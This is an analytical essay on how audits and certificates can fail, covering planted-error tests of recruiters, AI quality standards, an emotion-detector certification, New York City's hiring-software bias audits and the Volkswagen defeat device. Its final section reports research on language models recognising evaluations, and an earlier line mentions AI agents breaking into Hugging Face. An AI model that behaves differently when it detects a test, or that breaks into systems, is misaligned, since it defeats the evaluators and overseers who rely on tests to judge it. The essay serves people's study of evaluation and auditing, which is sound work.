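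To tell the groups apart, someone has to know in advance which recommendations are wrong. The employer can arrange this by adding fictional applicants to the reviewers' queue, some with clearly wrong recommendations, and then count how many of those the reviewers correct. With 50 planted errors, the weaker group would catch about 15 (30%) and the better group about 45 (90%). The margins of error are roughly plus or minus 13 and 8 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. Distinguishing 80% from 90% would take several times as many planted errors. The employer should also include fictional applicants with correct recommendations, to find out how often reviewers reverse those.

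Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, already tests airport security screeners by adding realistic fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling them straight away whether they caught or missed each one. AESIA, by contrast, would allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in a live system could cause a real one. This worry is reasonable. In hiring, a fictional applicant could take a real person's interview slot, though the software could prevent that by removing fictional applicants before the employer sends any invitations. Testing during normal work is worth this trouble because recruiters are likely to be more careful in a training session than on a busy afternoon.

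The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. Recruiters who notice that a recommended nurse has no nursing qualification may still miss a slightly unfair ranking. To test for bias across many vacancies, the employer could copy the American experiment by showing different recruiters similar fictional applicants, with recommendations that favour different groups, and checking whether the recruiters follow the recommendations. The employer should also plant errors sparingly. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, adding 50 errors to a queue of 1,000 would double the number of errors and might make reviewers unusually alert. Spreading the same 50 over 10,000 cases would raise the error rate only to about 5.5%.

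The provider can then use the result in its risk file. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the share of cases with an uncorrected error is *e* × (1 − *c*). A provider that sets a 1% limit on uncorrected errors for a system with a 5% error rate needs reviewers who catch at least 80% of the errors, and more if they also reverse some correct recommendations. The provider can measure the catch rate with a sample of recruiters before sale, but each employer would have to repeat the test with its own staff and workload. If the recruiters catch only 30% of the errors, the provider has to make the software more accurate, or the employer has to change how its recruiters work.

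## What an audit checklist and a certificate can show

Planting errors in a live queue would show how many mistakes an employer's recruiters catch, but few auditors have time to do this. An auditor may have only a few days at a company to cover dozens of clauses, and the company may dispute any criticism in the report. Auditors therefore have reason to prefer some kinds of evidence over others.

### From a clause to an audit criterion

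Suppose a clause requires the hiring company to control changes to its software. The auditor has to decide what counts as control. A likely criterion is that every change has a record containing a description, a test result and a manager's signature dated before release.

Such records are easy to sample. If the company made 200 changes in a year and 10% lack a signature, a random sample of 20 will include at least one unsigned change about 89% of the time. Another auditor who checks the same 20 records will get the same result, and if the company objects, the auditor can point to the empty signature box.

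The software's behaviour is much harder to audit. To find out whether a change made the rankings worse, the auditor needs a set of applicants whose correct ranking is known, a limit on how much worse is acceptable, and the skill to run the test. Two auditors might choose different applicants and get different results, and the company could dispute both. The auditor therefore has good reasons to check the record of the company's own test instead.

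But a sample of records can't reveal a fault they all share. If the company's usual test never compares how women and men are ranked, all 200 changes have passed an inadequate test, and the auditor could read every record and find nothing wrong.

EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, allows both document review and real-world testing as evidence. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the text that went to public enquiry in October 2025. That text defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that requirements have been fulfilled, and a note allows the evidence to come from document review. For risks to fundamental rights, another note suggests tests in real-world conditions, independent experts and consultation with people who might be affected. These would be much better evidence, but they are optional, since the note's wording is that verification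 "can include" them.

### Do better processes make better products?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has long argued that an organisation has to become auditable before anyone can audit it. It sets up procedures and records partly so that an auditor has something to check. Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) focuses on the audit trail, the chain of records an auditor uses to follow what happened. Producing the trail makes people inclined to keep producing it. At the hiring company, engineers who have to attach a test result to every change may come to prefer tests that give a tidy result, and new engineers will copy the form.

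Power accepts that auditing "may be value-enhancing", and there is good evidence that better processes can improve products. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) studied 7,545 defects that a large software firm recorded over twenty years while building an inventory system. In that time the firm rose from the lowest to the highest of five levels on a widely used scale of process maturity. As its processes improved, defects became less likely to be severe, especially in large or complex projects.

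This was only one firm, and its staff and tools may have improved over twenty years for other reasons. Harter and colleagues also mention a weaker result from Hewlett-Packard, which had aimed to cut both its overall defect rate and its serious defects by a factor of ten. After nine years, the overall rate had fallen by a factor of six, but serious defects by a factor of only 2.5.

Certification can also be associated with better results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared injury records at American workplaces with and without certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer, and the researchers tried to separate this difference from the effect of certification.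 In other countries or industries, certification may attract a different kind of firm.

These studies are evidence that process audits can do more than produce paperwork. But safety managers know what an injury is and can see whether the number is falling, while companies that sell AI often lack such a clear measure. In the software study, better processes helped less when a project's requirements were "ambiguous, unclear or incomplete", and a legal duty to be appropriately accurate fits that description. A requirement can also be clear but rest on a false assumption. The study didn't examine that case, but a disciplined team would presumably just meet the wrong requirement more reliably.

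### What each certificate covers

A company can truthfully call itself "certified" on the basis of quite different examinations.

| Certificate or assessment | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its work on AI | Whether a particular system works |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management system for the AI Act | Whether the provider's tests measure the right thing |
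| Notified body's certificate under the AI Act | The quality management system and a system's technical documentation | Behaviour that the documentation doesn't describe |
| Fraunhofer's AI assessment catalogue | The properties of a particular system | Whether the system complies with the Act |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for setting up, running and improving an AI management system. A related 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers beyond the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. This should make certificates from different certifiers easier to compare. However, even a very competent certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 still examines the organisation.

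The scope printed on a certificate matters as much as the name of the standard. Suppose the hiring company's certificate covers "development and maintenance of candidate-ranking software at the Vienna office". If a team in Lisbon builds the scheduling agent, the certificate provides no evidence about the agent, even if the company advertises the agent with the certifier's logo.

Under the enquiry text of EN 18286, the provider also decides which AI systems its quality management system covers, taking into account the legal requirements and each AI system's intended purpose. The hiring company's decision that its scheduling agent was not high-risk could therefore keep the agent out of the quality management system, and an auditor reviewing only what the quality management system covers might never see the agent.

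The text covers many topics, including staff competence, data management, suppliers, changes to systems, serious incidents and monitoring after sale. But it defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also includes what customers expect. The narrower definition keeps auditors focused on the law, but a system can fully meet it and still be dangerous in a way that the Act does not cover.

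CEN also lets providers choose how to show that a system meets the Act's essential requirements. They can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or a method of their own. For example, a maker of fall detectors could develop its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment. Until the standards on the other topics are ready, two hiring companies could have equally good quality systems and test their rankings in completely different ways.

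The most useful definition in the enquiry text may be "validation", which means verifying that a system meets requirements that are "adequate for an intended purpose". The example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which can be validated separately for human blood serum. An auditor could use this definition to ask whether a test is suitable, as well as whether the company ran it and the system passed.

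### Policy that assumes AI works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that AI policy too often skips this question. They call the belief that AI products work the "functionality assumption". Fairness researchers, for example, often look for a compromise between fairness and accuracy, which presupposes that the system is accurate. An explanation of how to get a better score helps a rejected applicant only if the score measures something relevant. According to Raji and colleagues, audits of hiring tools mostly compare selection rates between groups and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the predictions.

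They put functionality first because regulators need to weigh a product's benefits against its harms only if it works. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and shouldn't be on the market.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, taken from a database that journalists helped compile, to show how AI products fail. Some systems were given impossible tasks. Others had engineering mistakes, developed problems after deployment, or were sold with false claims. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud.

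Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection can't show how common failure is. AI has also become far more capable since 2021, which makes their examples a poor guide to what current systems can do. A rule based on the assumption that AI doesn't work can therefore be as mistaken as one that assumes it does. They also called worries about losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature", which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

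They also acknowledge that some regulators do check functionality. They say the American Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software strongly emphasize performance, and that the draft AI Act required controls on safety and performance before sale.

Their argument has held up best for what they call "conceptually impossible" tasks, in which the data have no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict. More computing or a better model would not help. One of their examples is detecting emotions from faces, for which one attempt at certification is unusually well documented.

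### An emotion detector that met its criteria

RIOT is an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and software changes the plot of a film according to the emotion it detects. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt this software and assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthiness. They covered only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for the other four.

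The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time. Further testing showed that it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% each emotion would get in an even split. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. Nobody could have learned this from the accuracy figure alone. The images came with no information on race, gender or age, so the researchers could not check for bias.

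They then improved the system by enlarging the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to more than 300,000 and adding a third collection of photographs. They also altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, blur, head coverings and hair across the face. To compare demographic groups, they labelled the photographs using FairFace, a program that estimates race, gender and age from a face.

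| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 percentage points |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

The new model exceeded the minimum accuracy of 60%, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. This is some evidence for the defenders of process checks, since answering the questionnaire led the researchers to look for faults that were not visible in the original documentation. It is hard to say how much the catalogue contributed to the improvement, because the new model was much larger and would probably have done better anyway. The researchers also added photographs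 to the evaluation data, so the accuracy figures for the old and new models are not strictly comparable.

Some of the passes look generous. Accuracy for people over 70 was at least 22 percentage points below that for every other age group. The researchers set this aside because they could not find more photographs of old people, who are not the installation's main audience, though they say other uses would require a solution. They also count higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. But if the average covers the same test images, the new model's average confidence is about 79%, while its accuracy is only 68%. The old model's confidence was lower than its accuracy. A better criterion would compare confidence with accuracy, so that a model couldn't do well just by having higher confidence in its wrong answers.

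The tests that Autischer and colleagues report measured accuracy against the labels in collections of photographs, not whether a face reveals what a person feels. The labels mainly reflect what someone thought a face expressed or what a person had been asked to pose, so a model could match every label and still be wrong about what the people in the pictures felt.

### Whether faces reveal emotions

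*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the main scientific review of whether people reliably make a particular face when they feel an emotion, such as scowling when angry, and whether that face is specific to the emotion. It covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. A scowl is poor evidence of anger if angry people often don't scowl or if people also scowl for other reasons.

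Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from them. Expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within a single situation. Raji and colleagues go a little too far when they call reading emotions from faces conceptually impossible, because faces and feelings are somewhat related, though too weakly to support confident claims about an individual from the face alone.

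Barrett and colleagues also object to the word "accuracy" in studies where people match faces to emotions, because these studies measure agreement between observers. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, similarly warn that researchers confuse how people respond to a face with how well they can tell what the other person feels, partly because many studies use posed faces. The 68% in the certification exercise is best understood as agreement with the labels.

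More recent research supports emotion recognition somewhat more. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people's reactions to 2,185 emotional videos in North America, Europe and Japan. They could use facial reactions to predict "with remarkable accuracy" the average feeling a video produced, but individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could perhaps use such a system to learn how audiences respond to a scene, but RIOT has to judge one viewer at a time.

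The choice of emotions matters too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested 13 kinds of emotion in photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. RIOT's software looks for fear and surprise, but also for anger, which was not one of those three.

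In an art installation, a wrong guess leads to a different film. The same model would be much more dangerous if border police used it to pick out frightened travellers for questioning. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble expresses serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis. Most other uses are legal but classed as high-risk. For those, the Act's protection relies on the assumption that an accuracy assessment would expose a system that can't detect emotions.

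An assessor could test this by asking viewers what they felt during the film and comparing their answers with the software's. People don't always describe their feelings correctly, but the comparison would at least concern the viewer's emotion. The word "validation" in the text of EN 18286 should prompt this sort of check, but a provider that has already accepted the labels as true may not think to do it.

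### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how much a certificate is worth. Let *u* be the share of systems that are unsafe before the audit, *b* the share of unsafe systems that pass, and *a* the share of safe systems that pass. The share of certified systems that are unsafe is then:

*u* × *b* / (*u* × *b* + (1 − *u*) × *a*)

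Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a good audit passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. A second audit is identical except that a false assumption makes it pass 90% of the unsafe systems. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI audits.

| | Good audit | Audit with a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
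| Unsafe systems that pass | 40 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Share of certified systems that are unsafe | 5% | 19% |
| Share of rejected systems that are unsafe | 80% | 33% |

Before the audit, a buyer who picked a system at random had a 20% chance of getting an unsafe one. The good audit cuts this to 5%, but the flawed one cuts it only to 19%. The flawed audit is also unfair to companies, because two thirds of the systems it rejects are safe.

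Making the flawed audit stricter does not necessarily help. If the auditor demanded much more paperwork and passed only 50% of safe systems and 47% of unsafe ones, 19% of certified systems would still be unsafe. The certificate's value depends on how much more often safe systems pass than unsafe ones. Many companies would fail this stricter audit, which might make the certificate look more valuable than it is.

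A second auditor, like a second person confirming a biometric match, helps only if they tend to miss different things from the first. If two good auditors made mistakes independently, 4% of unsafe systems and about 90% of safe ones would pass both audits, and about 1% of the systems with both certificates would be unsafe. But if both auditors worked from the same false assumption, the second would pass nearly every unsafe system that the first had passed.

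Buyers can also credit the audit with a difference that comes from which companies apply. Careful companies may be more likely to apply, as with the workplaces that sought safety certificates. If 10% of submitted systems were unsafe, compared with 20% of all systems on the market, about 9.5% of the systems that passed the flawed audit would be unsafe. Certified systems would then be about half as likely to be unsafe as the average system on the market, although the audit had lowered the unsafe share by only about half a percentage point.

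A buyer most needs to know *b*, the share of unsafe systems that pass, but certifiers can't get it from their ordinary records. The flawed audit passes 94% of systems, but a good audit would pass about the same share if nearly every system were safe. To tell these cases apart, someone has to run known-failure tests and count how many unsafe systems get a certificate.

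## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Outsiders can learn a good deal about audits by reading them, even without running known-failure tests. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. Researchers have since collected these audits, and state officials have checked how well the city enforces the law.

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. According to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later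 one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could therefore owe up to $374,000.

The law works only if employers can tell when software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, they admit it, and unfairness shows up as a difference in selection rates between the groups auditors compare.

### How the final rules narrowed the definition

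The council did not define "substantially assist or replace", so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under that definition, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a recruiter.

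The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that employers used to "modify" such a conclusion. Workforce Bulletin's *New Proposed Rules for NYC’s Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* reports that the department dropped this word in December. Morgan Lewis' *NYC postpones enforcement of AI bias law until April 2023* (2023) called the revised definition slightly narrower, but the effect may be larger. Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant second, sees a low score from the hiring software and moves the applicant down to tenth. The score changed the outcome, but the recruiter can argue that it didn't overrule anything. The final version, adopted in April 2023, widened the range of techniques that count as AI but kept the narrower test.

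Employers can also easily avoid the part about weights. An employer that gives the software's ranking a weight of 40%, and a skills test and an interview 30% each, needs an audit. It doesn't need one if it weights all three equally, even though it uses the same software and will probably hire mostly the same people. The employer sets the weights and can decide that the law doesn't apply without first showing them to anyone.

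An employer can also get this wrong in good faith. It might tell its recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several, without realising that they mostly follow it, as people did in the University of Washington's experiment.

Some tools fall outside the law however much they influence the result. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so software that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply needs no audit. A system like the one at the Danish job portal Jobindex would probably be exempt.

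### Working out the impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The rule is a rough guide and not the legal definition of discrimination.

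The department based the calculation on the federal guidelines but set no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. Laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission. This division of labour, which the council may have intended, works only if someone reads the published ratios and acts on them.

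A good ratio can also be misleading. A tool that selected applicants from large groups by lottery would score about 1.0 without measuring anyone's ability. Burrows (2026) explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under US civil rights law, it matters whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows, who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces this law, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the law's protections against unfair effects. The city borrowed the arithmetic but left out this consideration about job requirements. In one of the department's own examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor does not have to check whether the score predicts anything.

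The required categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could score 1.0 on all of them.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers can rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The ratio between the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 meets no women. Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, warned the department in January 2023 that some distributions of scores could make the metric misleading, according to the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

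### Small groups and pooled data

The same comment raised the problem of small samples. If a lottery gave each applicant a 50% chance of selection, the lower ratio would fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time with ten people in each of two groups, roughly one time in nine with 100 in each, and almost never with 1,000. Even the ratio of 0.75 above is weak evidence on its own, because a lottery would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points between two groups of that size about 14% of the time.

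The department's "culture fit" example includes groups of only four people. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. Two of the four women in the same category do, which gives them a ratio of 0.67, so the gap comes from one person's score. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but each of these groups makes up 2.4% of the 168 people in the example.

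Employers can get larger samples by pooling their data with that of other users of the same tool. This is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of chance, but it can hide what happens at a particular employer.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

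The small employer selects women at half the rate it selects men, but it can post the ratio of 0.95 as long as it gave the auditor its own data. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling can also create a gap where there is none. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 300 female applicants and selects 60% of each group, while another has 100 male and 700 female applicants and selects 20% of each. Neither employer favors men, but in the pooled data women's selection rate is 0.57 times men's. An auditor could avoid both errors by printing the employer's own figures next to the pooled ones, with a warning if the numbers are small.

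### What employers published

Early searches turned up very few audits. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), Wright and colleagues (2024) searched systematically and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues could not conclude that employers with neither had broken the law, because any of them might have decided that its software was not a covered tool. They called this situation "null compliance".

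Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, then spent hundreds of hours on a longer search. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance.

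More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of the individual ratios in their sample were above 0.8, because a full audit reports up to 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations. If each of the 23 had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios probably come from small groups and chance.

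A bigger difficulty is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer the missing information. In DCWP's first worked example, the software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it also assesses 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the software selected none of them and 1.27 if it selected all of them.

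Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits may not describe the tool at all. An employer without enough data can use "test data", for which DCWP deliberately set no requirements so that good practice could develop. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores should give a ratio near 1.0 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

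The rules leave other important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The department does not approve auditors. In January 2023 a member of the public warned it that auditing would become an industry with its own commercial interests, and that this industry would need rules too. Gerchick and colleagues later found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

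### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

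The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt wrote the article for DCI, a firm that conducts these bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

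The department took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. Its review could therefore identify an employer with a poor audit, but not one with no audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to check employers that publish nothing. This is a weak method because applicants normally learn about the software from the legally required notice. An employer that decides its software isn't covered sends no notice, so the applicant has no reason to complain. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would receive few complaints whether or not employers were complying.

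The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

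The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who arrived in early 2026 with a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The new staff could look for unaudited tools, which would go further than the department promised the Comptroller. A penalty against an employer that had published nothing would be much better evidence that enforcement had changed than a larger budget.

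### Was a narrow audit better than none?

The law can be defended on the grounds that its audit requires only a few calculations, so it is less likely than a demanding one to discourage employers from using hiring software. If the software makes fairer decisions than recruiters do, discouraging its use could leave applicants worse off. One commenter told the department in January 2023 that recruiters typically glance at a CV for ten seconds, decide on instinct and record no reasons.

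The law also produced information that few people outside these companies had before. Employers published unflattering ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino used published audits to draw lessons for other cities and states in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. Researchers probably would not have found all these gaps without a law to study.

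This defence is fairly convincing as long as readers understand how narrow the audits are. Some companies made them seem broader. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Schwarz, of the New York Civil Liberties Union, had warned the department while it was drafting the rules that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection.

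The most damaging assumption was probably that employers would know and say when they used a covered tool. A flawed ratio makes an audit less informative, but when an employer decides that its software isn't covered, there is no audit, no notice and probably no complaint. A better formula would have improved the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, but nobody knows how many other tools should have been audited. Some of the employers that disclosed nothing may well have been right that their software wasn't covered.

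This problem was foreseeable by 23 December 2022, when the department published the narrower definition, and arguably from the 2021 law itself. The department held another hearing in January 2023 and did not start enforcement until July, so it had time to ask how an inspector would find a covered tool at an employer that had posted nothing.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. This would make audits much easier to find, but employers that consider their software exempt would still not register. The city could address this by requiring a short filing for every hiring tool, including those employers consider exempt. The filing would state how much weight the employer gives the tool's output and, if it claims an exemption, why. An inspector could then ask for a sample of decisions and check how often recruiters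 departed from the tool's ranking.

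## Tests that the tested system can recognise

An inspector who samples an employer's past decisions sees how recruiters used a tool at work. Most technical tests instead take place in an artificial setting and rely on the assumption that the system will behave the same way in use.

Engineers can safely assume that a steel beam will behave in use as it does in a test. They can load a sample in a laboratory until it bends and rely on the result, because steel doesn't respond to being in a laboratory. Cold, rust and repeated loading affect steel, but engineers can reproduce them. The assumption can fail for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, as drivers do when they slow down for speed cameras. A test misleads in this way if the thing tested can tell that it is in a test and something makes it behave differently there.

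### Volkswagen and the driving cycle

A 2007 EU regulation rightly required manufacturers to build cars that met its emission limits "in normal use". It also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect. For new diesel cars, the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, eventually fell to 80 milligrams per kilometre.

The implementing rules, however, relied on a laboratory test. A technician put the car on rollers and followed the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds lasting just under 20 minutes. If the car passed this and the other checks, a national authority granted type approval, which allowed the manufacturer to sell every car of that type. The fixed sequence helped laboratories in different countries get similar figures for the same car. American regulators used a different sequence but the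 same basic method.

Both systems relied on the assumption that a car with low emissions on the test rollers would also have low emissions on the road. Volkswagen wrote software that made this false. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

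The evidence came from a research project that wasn't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers drove three cars around California with portable instruments that analysed the exhaust. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory.

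The third car, a BMW X5, generally met the limit on the road as well, except on a hilly rural route. Road driving alone therefore couldn't explain the Volkswagens' emissions. Three cars are far too few to show how common the problem was, but the results led Californian and federal regulators to investigate. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted what the software did.

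European regulators already had reason to doubt the laboratory test by 2011, when the Commission's Joint Research Centre had measured diesel cars on the road and found NOx emissions well above the limits. Some cars did not need software that recognised the test, because they ran their emission controls fully only within a range of temperatures that included the laboratory's. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Volkswagen software that ran the controls fully only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather.

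### Whether the gap closed

The EU began requiring on-road testing for new types of car in September 2017 and extended it to all new cars two years later. A tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, in roughly equal parts urban, rural and motorway, with portable instruments attached. Traffic and weather make each trip a little different. Software could perhaps still detect the instruments, but distinguishing the test from normal driving would be much harder.

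Legislators allowed cars to emit more on the road than the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise. They first allowed 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams per kilometre), then cut this to 1.43 times (114 milligrams) and later to 1.1 times (88 milligrams).

For NOx, most of the gap seems to have closed. In 2014 the ICCT found that diesel cars built to the 80-milligram standard emitted, on average, about seven times the limit when driven on the road. In later measurements, cars approved under the on-road test were much closer to the limit, although their emissions can still rise in conditions that the test excludes, such as extreme cold.

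The gap did not close for carbon dioxide, where the official figure still comes from a laboratory. The Commission reported in 2024, using data from fuel meters inside cars, that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times theirs. The official figures for plug-in hybrids were based on the assumption that drivers would charge them far more often than they did.

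### AI models that recognise evaluations

A language model reads the whole test, so it has more information to recognise it by than a car with a few sensors. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be an evaluation. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation higher about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

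Models also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from automated tests. Voicing the suspicion doesn't show that a model behaves differently as a result, and the evidence for such a change is less direct.

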